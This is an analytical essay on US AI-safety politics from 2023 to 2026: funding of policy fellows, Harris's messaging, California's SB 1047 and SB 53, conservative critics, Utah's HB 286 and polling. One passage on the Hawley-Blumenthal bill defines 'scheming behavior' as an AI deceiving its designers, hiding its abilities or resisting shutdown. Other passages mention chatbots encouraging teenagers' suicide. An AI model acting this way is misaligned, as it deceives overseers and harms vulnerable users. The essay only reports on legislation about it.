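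Effective altruists compare less favourably with technology companies on funding for congressional staff. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, found that technology companies also helped pay for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. According to a passage reproduced by the website belfry.rip, there were six of these fellows, backed by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows across Congress, agencies and think tanks. One source in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of effective altruists.

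Companies have since found other ways to reach congressional aides. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a trip to Austin on which a dozen aides met Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Sludge, 2026) reports that a nonprofit whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz paid for aides to visit San Francisco, Los Angeles and London.

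### Trying to lose the label

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That year, Moskovitz also transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Dario and Daniela Amodei distanced themselves from effective altruism, which suggests that the label was not helping them. However, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

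Staff of the Center for AI Safety founded a group called Humans First to make AI safety more appealing to conservatives, according to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement. The Dossier presented Humans First as a fake grassroots organisation and said NBC News had confirmed its connection to the center. Sacks called it "a censorship power play" in a post that drew more than 21 million views, according to the newsletter, and Musk found the story "troubling". Republicans can sincerely worry about AI regardless of who funds the campaigning, but the founders' connection to the center gave Sacks a better example of hidden influence than Cruz had found in 2024.

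Safety donors also set up separate political committees for Republicans and Democrats. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the committees' parent organisation, Public First Action, for keeping some donors anonymous.

Safety groups still lose support in the White House and among right-wing commentators because of the effective altruist label. In July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, revived the foreign-agent charge in a letter to the Justice Department about groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September with a warning about extinction, influencers on X quickly connected the calls for a slowdown with effective altruist money. The White House accused the movement in a memo of preferring "shrimp over families",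 according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* went further and alleged a premeditated campaign. Much of its evidence was about who had worked with whom. Page Hedley's organisation supported an open letter signed by 1,300 AI company employees, and the article connected Hedley to Bankman-Fried through a charity that had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Hedley began working there in 2024, after FTX had collapsed. Shared funders may explain how activists organised so quickly, but not why so many employees of competing companies signed the letter.

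The damage is harder to find in Congress. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Jay Obernolte of California, one of the three Republicans who signed the 2023 House letter to NIST, presented a draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026. It would fund and strengthen the renamed AI Safety Institute and, in exchange, preempt many state laws. Anthropic is the largest contributor on Obernolte's campaign committee's list, according to The Stanford Review. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi, a blogger who supports AI safety, wrote that he thought the attacks were having less and less effect, and noted that legislators, especially Democrats, were asking for meetings.

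The sums may soon become much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer put this at about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation in early 2026, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever donated. In July 2026, Leicht warned in *The Flood* that if such money went visibly to a few like-minded groups, it would energise opponents and could spoil the issue for everyone. He wanted donors to build a wider range of organisations and support candidates across the political spectrum.

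## Democratic messages on AI and the party's split over safety rules

Democrats seldom presented AI safety to voters as a Democratic cause in 2024, though Republicans spent much of the year describing it as one. Kamala Harris had defined AI safety broadly in 2023, but as a presidential candidate she spoke of AI mainly as a race with China. In California, Democrats held large majorities in both houses and passed the year's most ambitious AI safety bill over the objections of several of the party's members of Congress, but the state's Democratic governor vetoed it.

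### From London to the debate stage

Harris gave her fullest account of AI at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order and a day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with cyberattacks and with biological weapons that could endanger millions of people, and agreed that these threats were profound. She then suggested that AI could also be an existential threat to individuals, such as an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, or a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Her last example was disinformation, which she called existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum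 of AI risk".

She meant this as a redefinition of AI safety. A White House official had told reporters that defining the term was one of the speech's three goals, according to a pool report kept by The American Presidency Project (2023). The redefinition made political sense because some voters had already lost benefits to a bad algorithm, while nobody had yet died from a pathogen designed by AI. It also gave civil rights groups and people worried about catastrophe a reason to support the same policy.

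Harris used the term "AI safety" to cover both biological weapons and disinformation, and many Republicans heard any talk of fighting disinformation as a plan for censorship. In London she proposed no censorship, only tools to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. But a conservative who learned the term from her could reasonably think it involved policing speech. Trump promised to stop AI censorship a month after her speech, though there is no sign that he was responding to it.

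Both of her catastrophic examples involved people misusing AI, and she did not mention systems that escape human control. She called the companies' voluntary promises "an initial step" and asked Congress to legislate, saying that some technology companies put profit before safety when government does not oversee them.

The party platform was vaguer. Delegates adopted it by voice vote on 19 August 2024. Good Morning America's *DNC adopts platform that echoes Biden more than Harris* (2024) reports that the drafters had finished before Biden left the race and changed little afterwards. The platform had 92 pages and more than 41,000 words, about eight times the length of the Republican platform, according to Gradient Flow's *AI and Technology in the 2024 DNC Platform*. Seven paragraphs dealt with AI, though GZERO Media counted only three mentions of it. Tech Policy Press judged that technology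 policy was not a major priority of the document.

In those seven paragraphs, the party wrote of AI's "promise and peril", promised workers a say in how employers use it, and proposed more money for the AI Safety Institute to evaluate dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) complained that, apart from a ban on voice impersonation, the party seemed to be relying on guidelines that companies could ignore. The group pointed out that nobody relies on voluntary guidelines to prevent food poisoning or keep aircraft safe. The criticism of the party's proposals is fair, although Democrats were also running on Biden's order, which required developers to report their test results.

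Three days after the vote, Harris told the convention she would make sure America led the world "on space and artificial intelligence" and that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". GZERO Media found little else about AI in the convention's speeches. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who was studying AI at university, told GZERO that Harris had struck the right balance between competitiveness and guardrails. But his examples were things she had done as vice president, such as setting up the AI Safety Institute.

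Harris mentioned AI again when she debated Trump on 10 September. She was the first candidate to do so in a general-election presidential debate, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024). She said the country must invest in American technology "so that we win the race on AI, on quantum computing", but she did not mention AI's risks. Trump had sounded more worried earlier that year, when he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there".

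Harris's campaign pledged to make permanent a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data, and promised not to use AI-generated images or text in its own material. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), one of her advisers listed the party's concerns as voice cloning, fraud, bias and damage to democracy. The sharper attacks on Trump's AI policy came from people outside the campaign, notably two former White House technology advisers. Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024) criticised the Republican platform in *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, a week after delegates adopted it. Alondra Nelson later told Scientific American that a second Trump administration would neglect civil rights and give less support to workers whose employers monitor them. She was defending the broad definition of safety that Harris had given in London.

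The campaign mostly left AI safety alone. The Center for AI Policy cited a June poll in which 75 per cent of voters in both parties preferred a careful approach to AI over racing ahead, but a candidate gains little by raising an issue if both parties' voters agree on it and few of them base their vote on it. Harris also had little more than three months to campaign and was trying to keep the support of technology donors. *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published by the British think tank Chatham House the day before the election, concluded that both candidates wanted American dominance in AI but differed over the federal government's role in setting standards. Harris hardly told voters about this important difference.

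### SB 1047 in the legislature

While Harris was avoiding the subject, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was asking California legislators to pass a bill on it, SB 1047. The bill covered what its text called "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage; comparable destruction by a model acting with little human supervision; and other harms as grave. The third of these came closer to describing loss of control than anything in Harris's speech or in the plan from Romney and his fellow senators.

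The duties described earlier, including testing, outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, would have applied only to developers whose models exceeded the bill's cost and computing thresholds. These developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held a company liable if a model it directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Companies that rented out large-scale computing power would have had duties too. Zvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was, and following it. That roughly describes the paperwork, but the shutdown requirement and the liability would have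 been heavier obligations.

Wiener answered complaints about startups by pointing to the bill's thresholds, which most startups would never reach. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), he said he would support a federal law, but Congress had been slow to regulate technology, so California had a responsibility to lead. He also often said that the companies themselves acknowledged the dangers. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that prominent people in the industry, including many who had raised safety concerns before, were dismissing those concerns as science fiction to fight the bill.

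The state senate passed an early version in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute, an unofficial website about the bill. In August the Assembly's appropriations committee split along party lines. The full Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records how each member voted but not their party. Sorting the names by party allows a comparison with the Assembly's votes on two other AI bills that day.

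| Bill | Democrats for–against | Republicans for–against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, catastrophic harm from the largest models | 46–7 | 2–9 |
| AB 2655, deceptive election deepfakes on large platforms | 59–0 | 0–8 |
| SB 942, tools to detect and label AI-generated content | 58–0 | 15–0 |

Among members who voted on SB 1047, 87 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans supported it. Seven more Democrats and six more Republicans were present that day but did not vote on the bill. The parties were further apart on the election deepfakes bill, which set rules for how platforms handle political speech, and they fully agreed on the labelling bill. Only SB 1047 divided Democrats.

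The Republican votes against SB 1047 are weak evidence that Republicans already saw AI safety as a Democratic position, because California Republicans often vote against business regulation. The 11 members who voted against a textile recycling bill that same afternoon were all Republicans, including Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, the only Republicans who supported SB 1047.

Opposition had grown since May, even though Wiener had accepted amendments that made the bill milder. The two chambers are not directly comparable, but the most likely reason is that the industry and its allies in Congress had begun to campaign seriously against the bill.

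### Pelosi, the House Democrats and the veto

The most famous of those allies was Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco. In August she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" to making California a leader in AI that protects consumers, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent Silicon Valley districts, were among eight California House Democrats who asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Lofgren had told Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and did little about visible harms such as misinformation and discrimination.

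Politico reported another explanation for Pelosi's statement, that Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi rejected this on a KQED radio programme, saying that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections" and that she did not want California "going down a bad path". A family motive is not needed to explain her opposition, since Lofgren and Khanna took the same side and had no such motive.

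Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He disagreed that California had no business regulating matters of national security, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

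His main objection was to the thresholds. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a reason to add small models to the bill, or to let regulators add them later, but a poor reason to leave large ones unregulated. A stronger version of his objection is that cost is only a rough guide to danger, so a threshold fixed in law may cover the wrong models within a few years.

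Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. IBM's Christina Montgomery had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023. Regulating by use works well for bias, because a hiring program can discriminate only if somebody uses it for hiring. But it works badly for the harms SB 1047 covered, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous even if the company sells it for writing emails.

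Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was actually developing. He pointed to guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was writing and to his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure. He asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to analyse the risks of leading models. Li had publicly opposed the bill, so Wiener's supporters had some reason to doubt the group would endorse a similar one. Wiener called the veto a setback for people who believe in overseeing very large companies, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

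### Interests and ideas

A wish to protect a Californian industry could explain the positions of Pelosi, Lofgren, Khanna and Newsom, who all depended in some way on the technology companies' success. Pelosi called the state "the birthplace of AI". But that motive explains the Assembly vote much less well. Marc Berman, whose district included Palo Alto, voted for the bill, as did Matt Haney and Phil Ting of San Francisco. Evan Low of Silicon Valley voted against it, but so did Jasmeet Bains of Bakersfield, a city better known for oil. National figures may have felt more pressure than local ones because they raise money from the whole industry.

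These Democrats were also willing to regulate technology companies. Assembly Democrats voted unanimously to make large platforms deal with election deepfakes, and Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto. Those laws probably cost the companies less than SB 1047 would have. Still, the pattern suggests that many Democrats treated visible harms differently from hypothetical ones.

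Civil rights groups had been drawing that distinction for years. Those who defended Biden's order as a protection against biased decisions had little to defend in SB 1047, which had almost nothing to do with bias. The tests Newsom raised, critical decisions and sensitive data, fit their concerns much better than Wiener's. Harris had said in London that safety should cover both kinds of harm. The bill covered only one, so Lofgren could oppose it without contradicting her. A supporter of the bill could reply that no law covers everything, and that California was passing other bills on deepfakes and misinformation in the same weeks.

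Open-source advocates had a separate complaint, about models that anyone can download and that developers cannot recall after release. It mattered to Democrats because university researchers rely on such models, as well as investors. Li had argued that the bill would hurt academic research and small companies. This argument was about who would bear the burden of safety, so people could accept it and still believe that the risks were serious.

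Organised labour was more favourable to SB 1047. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign it, although its members' immediate problem was studios and software companies copying their faces and voices. Newsom signed two bills on that problem less than two weeks before he vetoed SB 1047. Those bills gave the union what it needed most, so he had less to fear from disappointing it over catastrophic risk. None of the large Democratic constituencies treated SB 1047 as its first priority. Most of the pressure to sign it came from AI safety groups and researchers, who account for few votes.

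### SB 53 and the question of preemption

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. It does not require an outside audit or a way to shut a model down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas a company that spent $1.1 billion on a model could have owed $110 million under SB 1047.

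Newsom's approval of SB 53 suggests that his objection to SB 1047's thresholds mattered less than he had claimed. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it also leaves out the small, specialised models he had warned about. He probably objected more to SB 1047's liability and intrusive duties, and could accept a law based mainly on disclosure. By then, Trump had also revoked Biden's order and Congress had passed no replacement, and Newsom had said California might have to act alone in that situation.

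With Wiener and Newsom on the same side, California's Democrats had a law to defend just as Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from enforcing such laws. National party leaders were slow to defend it. In early December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, would not take a position on preempting state laws and said it "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". The progressive group Demand Progress responded with a poll of 2,257 likely voters. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reported that 56 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of independents wanted Jeffries and Chuck Schumer to work to block the Republican policy. Among Democrats, 61 per cent said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted for preemption, and 15 per cent said they would be more likely.

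An advocacy group commissioned that polling to put pressure on Jeffries, and people tell pollsters that many things would change their vote. Still, the results suggest that he was not following his own voters when he kept quiet. He may have wanted room to negotiate, or to avoid a quarrel among his members and donors. The group's policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, said voters were angry about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. She did not lead with catastrophic risk either, and her argument was much closer to Harris's examples in London than to SB 1047.

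### Whether a divided party can take a side

Climate change suggests that AI safety could become a partisan issue even though Democrats openly disagreed about it. A party can be one side of an issue if most of its members lean the same way and the other party leans firmly against them. In June 2009 the House passed a bill to cap carbon emissions. Democrats voted 211 to 44 for it, and Republicans voted 168 to 8 against. About 83 per cent of the Democrats who voted supported the bill, slightly less than the share of Assembly Democrats who voted for SB 1047. Coal-state Democrats kept resisting climate bills for years, but climate still became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics.

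The two cases differ in what voters could have learned from party leaders. In 2009 the Democratic president and the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, both wanted the climate bill. In 2024 the Democratic nominee talked about winning the AI race, Pelosi opposed the main safety bill, and the governor of the largest Democratic state vetoed it. Musk, Trump's biggest donor, supported the bill. Democrats who looked to their leaders for guidance would not have learned that supporting AI safety was the Democratic position, and the clearest statement that it was appeared in the Republican platform.

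## Conservatives who rejected the deregulatory line

The 2024 Republican platform described Biden's AI rules as left-wing, but many conservatives never accepted that government should leave AI companies alone. The critics included Senator Josh Hawley, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, several governors, and family policy groups. All the prominent critics had backed Trump in the 2024 general election. They had different complaints about AI, and only some feared catastrophe.

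### What they objected to

Many of these conservatives distrusted large technology companies because of earlier fights over content moderation. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, and later that year Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law to penalise platforms that banned political candidates. Conservatives who thought these companies had censored them did not want to trust the industry with a more powerful technology. DeSantis was still writing in April 2026 that voters had elected Republicans to protect freedom against "the Big Tech cartel" (WGCU, 2026). Vance shared this distrust in 2024 but concluded instead that the big companies would write any new rules to suit themselves.

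Others were mainly worried about children. In October 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed banning minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. ParentsRISE!, an online safety campaign group, told Utah's leaders that the risks of AI "are not hypothetical", according to News From The States. Opponents of SB 1047 had dismissed catastrophic risk as hypothetical, but that objection did not apply to harm that children had already suffered.

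Defenders of states' rights objected to the moratorium, the 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the House bill that contained it, then said she had not known it was there and would have voted no. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a group of 17 Republican governors in writing to congressional leaders against it. This opposition helped defeat it in the Senate. Defending a state's power to make laws does not require believing that AI is especially dangerous, but Greene also said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

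Hawley and Bannon also worried about job losses. Bannon warned that AI would destroy the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties depend on. Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed that large employers report the jobs they cut because of AI.

The remaining complaint was about human dignity. DeSantis objected to technology "that will supplant us as human beings", WUSF (2026) reported. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson interviewed Sam Altman in September 2025 and pressed him on whose morality ChatGPT follows. Many religious conservatives believe that people's worth does not depend on being useful. They could therefore regret a machine that did everything better than humans, even if it hurt nobody and made everyone richer, so promising economic growth does not address their objection.

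### Who argued from catastrophic risk

During the campaign, in April 2024, Tucker Carlson suggested on Joe Rogan's podcast that people should destroy data centres if AI was going to be bad for humanity. In May 2025, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting AI that cures diseases but opposing smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. In October 2025, Steve Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

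DeSantis is harder to place because his legislation covered consumers and children, but he also said "There needs to be a way to pull the plug," which is close to what people who fear losing control of AI want. Sanders and most of the child-safety campaigners did not base their arguments on catastrophic risk.

The most detailed conservative proposal on catastrophic risk was a bill that Hawley introduced with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025. Their 2023 plan had not mentioned AI that escapes human control. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines "loss-of-control scenario", "scheming behavior" and "artificial superintelligence". Scheming behavior means that an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to prevent a shutdown.

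The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, including classified tests and attacks by skilled red teams. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered system, even as a free download, without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

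The bill sets no minimum test result, so a company that took part and supplied what the department requested could release its model even if the tests went badly. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

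Hawley kept his other concerns in the bill, which counts "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" as an AI incident, alongside loss of control and weapons. This makes the bill more appealing to conservatives who care about jobs, but testers can check whether a model resists shutdown much more directly than they can measure its effect on wages. The bill also defines loss of control very broadly, including any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could describe an ordinary software fault.

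The bill was far more intrusive than the reporting rule that Trump had revoked, and Hawley presented it as a way to put Americans first. He complained in his office's statement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), that AI's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) took the bill as evidence that both parties still wanted to address AI's biggest risks, even as the White House warned that regulation could hurt innovation and competition with China. But no other Republican had co-sponsored it by November 2025, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it and had done nothing more with it by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

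### The White House and the Utah bill

State legislators gave the White House a more immediate problem. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans, imposed civil penalties for noncompliance, and protected employees who reported safety concerns. The bill resembled New York's RAISE Act, signed by a Democratic governor, but won unanimous support in committee, according to PYMNTS.

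On 12 February the White House's intergovernmental affairs office sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader of the Utah Senate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), describes the bill as "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", without explaining why. According to *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a Model Republic commentary critical of the administration, White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times and told him that no changes would help. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked.

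Fiefia argued for the bill by telling the House about Adam, a teenager who he said had learned from a chatbot how to end his life. He blamed the company, which he said had released the chatbot early to beat a competitor and had ignored its own safety protocols. His argument connected child safety to the safety of advanced models, since a published plan would let outsiders see when a company breaks its own rules. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that Casey Snider, the House's Republican majority leader, then moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote.

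An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a promise. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, which the article called a compromise with Trump voters who opposed the order. The accusation is partly right. Fiefia's HB 286 also covered the safety of advanced models in general, which the exception did not clearly protect. But if that had been the only problem, Fiefia could have removed that part and kept a child-safety bill. The White House called the bill unfixable, which made it hard to believe that it would have accepted such a change.

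The number of votes the memo changed is unclear, but the bill's supporters were sure it mattered. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating enough confusion to doom the bill. Advocates put up billboards against David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser. Axios also quoted a protest letter that called state action on AI "fully consistent with conservative principles". Fiefia told Politico he was disappointed that "an unelected federal bureaucrat" was discouraging states from dealing with their own problems, a complaint conservatives had often made about officials in Democratic administrations.

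### DeSantis's bill of rights

DeSantis had more power in Florida than Fiefia had in Utah, but his bill also failed. SB 482, his "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", would have required a parent's consent before a child used a companion chatbot and would have told people when they were dealing with AI. It would also have restricted some uses of people's likenesses and limited government contracts with certain AI suppliers, according to Florida State University College of Law's *AI Governance*. None of these provisions would have let anyone switch off a dangerous model, despite DeSantis's remark about pulling the plug.

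The Florida Senate passed the bill 35 to 2 in March 2026. The House, which Republicans also controlled, did not take it up, and its leaders agreed with Trump that the federal government should take charge of AI (The Capitolist, *DeSantis' artificial intelligence regulations stall in House*, 2026). DeSantis then added AI to the agenda of a special session in April, and the Senate approved a refiled version 37 to 1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). The House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to consider it because no House member had filed a bill on AI (Mitchell, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*, 2026). DeSantis cited the lack of House bills as proof that House Republicans were siding with the industry, and said it would be interesting to see them campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts".

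Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) treated the fight as a sign of a Republican divide over state regulation. That is reasonable, but Florida's House had other motives. Caputo's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) pointed out that the House under Perez opposed most of DeSantis's ideas. In April, the House also ignored his proposal on vaccine exemptions. The Utah case is therefore better evidence of Trump's influence over state Republicans. House leaders in both states kept members from casting a final vote on the bill, so there is no record of how many Republicans would have defied the White House.

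### What Republican voters told pollsters

Politico's *Poll*, a May 2026 article about a split over Trump's AI agenda, reported that only 13 per cent of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted it either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles and let companies work out the details. The combined figure exaggerates the demand for strict rules, because the two policies are very different and a technology investor could probably accept the second. Asked about AI as a whole, 42 per cent said its benefits outweighed its risks and 42 per cent said the reverse.

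Politico also separated voters who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from his other voters:

| Share of each group who said | MAGA Trump voters | Other Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| Safe, well-regulated AI matters more, even if China develops faster | 42% | 54% |
| The administration has done enough to keep the US ahead on AI | 55% | 43% |

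Trump's most committed supporters were the most comfortable with his AI policy, but even they were evenly split over safety and the race with China. 42 per cent put safety first, and 42 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. Dean Ball, who had helped to write the administration's AI Action Plan, concluded that most Republican voters did not accept that "no regulation is the optimal outcome", but he also thought that Americans did not want to shut AI down.

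The results offer less support for states' rights. Among Trump voters, 59 per cent wanted the federal government to set the rules and 24 per cent wanted to leave them to the states. Harris voters were slightly less likely to choose the federal government.

In June 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, polled 763 people who had voted in 2024 and found 55 per cent against the moratorium on state AI laws and 18 per cent for it. That November it asked about "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would stop states from regulating AI, and found 57 per cent against and 19 per cent for. Some people may have disliked the use of a military bill more than the policy. Voters who prefer a national law can also object to Congress cancelling state laws before it has written one.

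The Institute for Family Studies said its later survey of 6,200 voters found that Trump voters in Republican-leaning states favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies and hold them liable for harm. Respondents also agreed more with arguments about AI from Pope Leo XIV and Hawley than with those from Andreessen, though such comparisons depend heavily on which statements the researchers choose. The institute acknowledged that it had campaigned against preemption but said it had tried to word its questions neutrally. Respondents who said they would vote against a candidate over AI might still vote on prices or immigration.

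Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, commissioned another poll, which surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71 per cent wanted the law to require independent security tests for the most advanced systems, 17 per cent preferred voluntary tests by companies, and 12 per cent wanted no testing standards. Asked to choose between two Trump officials, 71 per cent chose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said the government would make sure "things stay safe", and 12 per cent chose Sacks, by then out of his post, who had said the private sector should be allowed to "cook".

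That question was unfair to Sacks, since few people would choose a slogan about cooking over a promise of safety. Another question let people choose a review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or "neither". The question about testing is more useful because it gave people a clear way to reject regulation. The poll also shows that Republicans no longer had to oppose their party's leaders to support safety tests. The White House was already considering tests of advanced models, and Trump ordered a voluntary review the following month.

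Republican voters supported rules for AI without becoming more hostile to it. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported in April 2026 that 57 per cent of MAGA Republicans viewed AI favourably. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that concern about AI in daily life had fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans since 2023. Hawley and Bannon had not made the Republican base more anxious about AI, but people can like AI and still want the government to test it, as most do with medicines.

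### The tech right's reply

Supporters of the deregulatory line responded mainly by pointing to competition with China. Trump, Cruz and Sacks have all argued that strict rules could make the United States lose its lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). If a hostile government developed the most powerful AI first, American safety tests would do little to protect Americans from it. This argument appeals particularly to Republicans. In mid-2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 66 per cent of Republicans preferred policies limiting rapid AI development, but that the threat of Chinese leadership could weaken their support. In October 2026 Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to prioritise competing with China, though most people in both parties wanted government to keep AI under human control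 (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

The China argument is stronger against some rules than others. A long safety review could delay a model that the army or American companies need, but requiring a parent's consent before a child talks to a companion chatbot would hardly slow research. And if nobody can control a very powerful system, Americans are not safe just because an American company built it first.

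The tech right also argued that lighter regulation would bring growth through investment, new businesses and new jobs. Republican voters do care about growth, but this argument assumes that displaced workers will share in it, which Hawley and Bannon doubted. It also doesn't address parents and pastors whose objections weren't economic.

The strongest reply to the governors was that 50 sets of rules would burden AI companies. Trump's December order said that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that state laws stood in the way. A model sold online reaches every state, so its developer might have to meet different definitions, deadlines and reporting duties in each. Conservatives who defended Utah's right to regulate AI were also defending California's, and large states would have the most power because a company that could not easily make a separate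 product for California might follow its rules everywhere.

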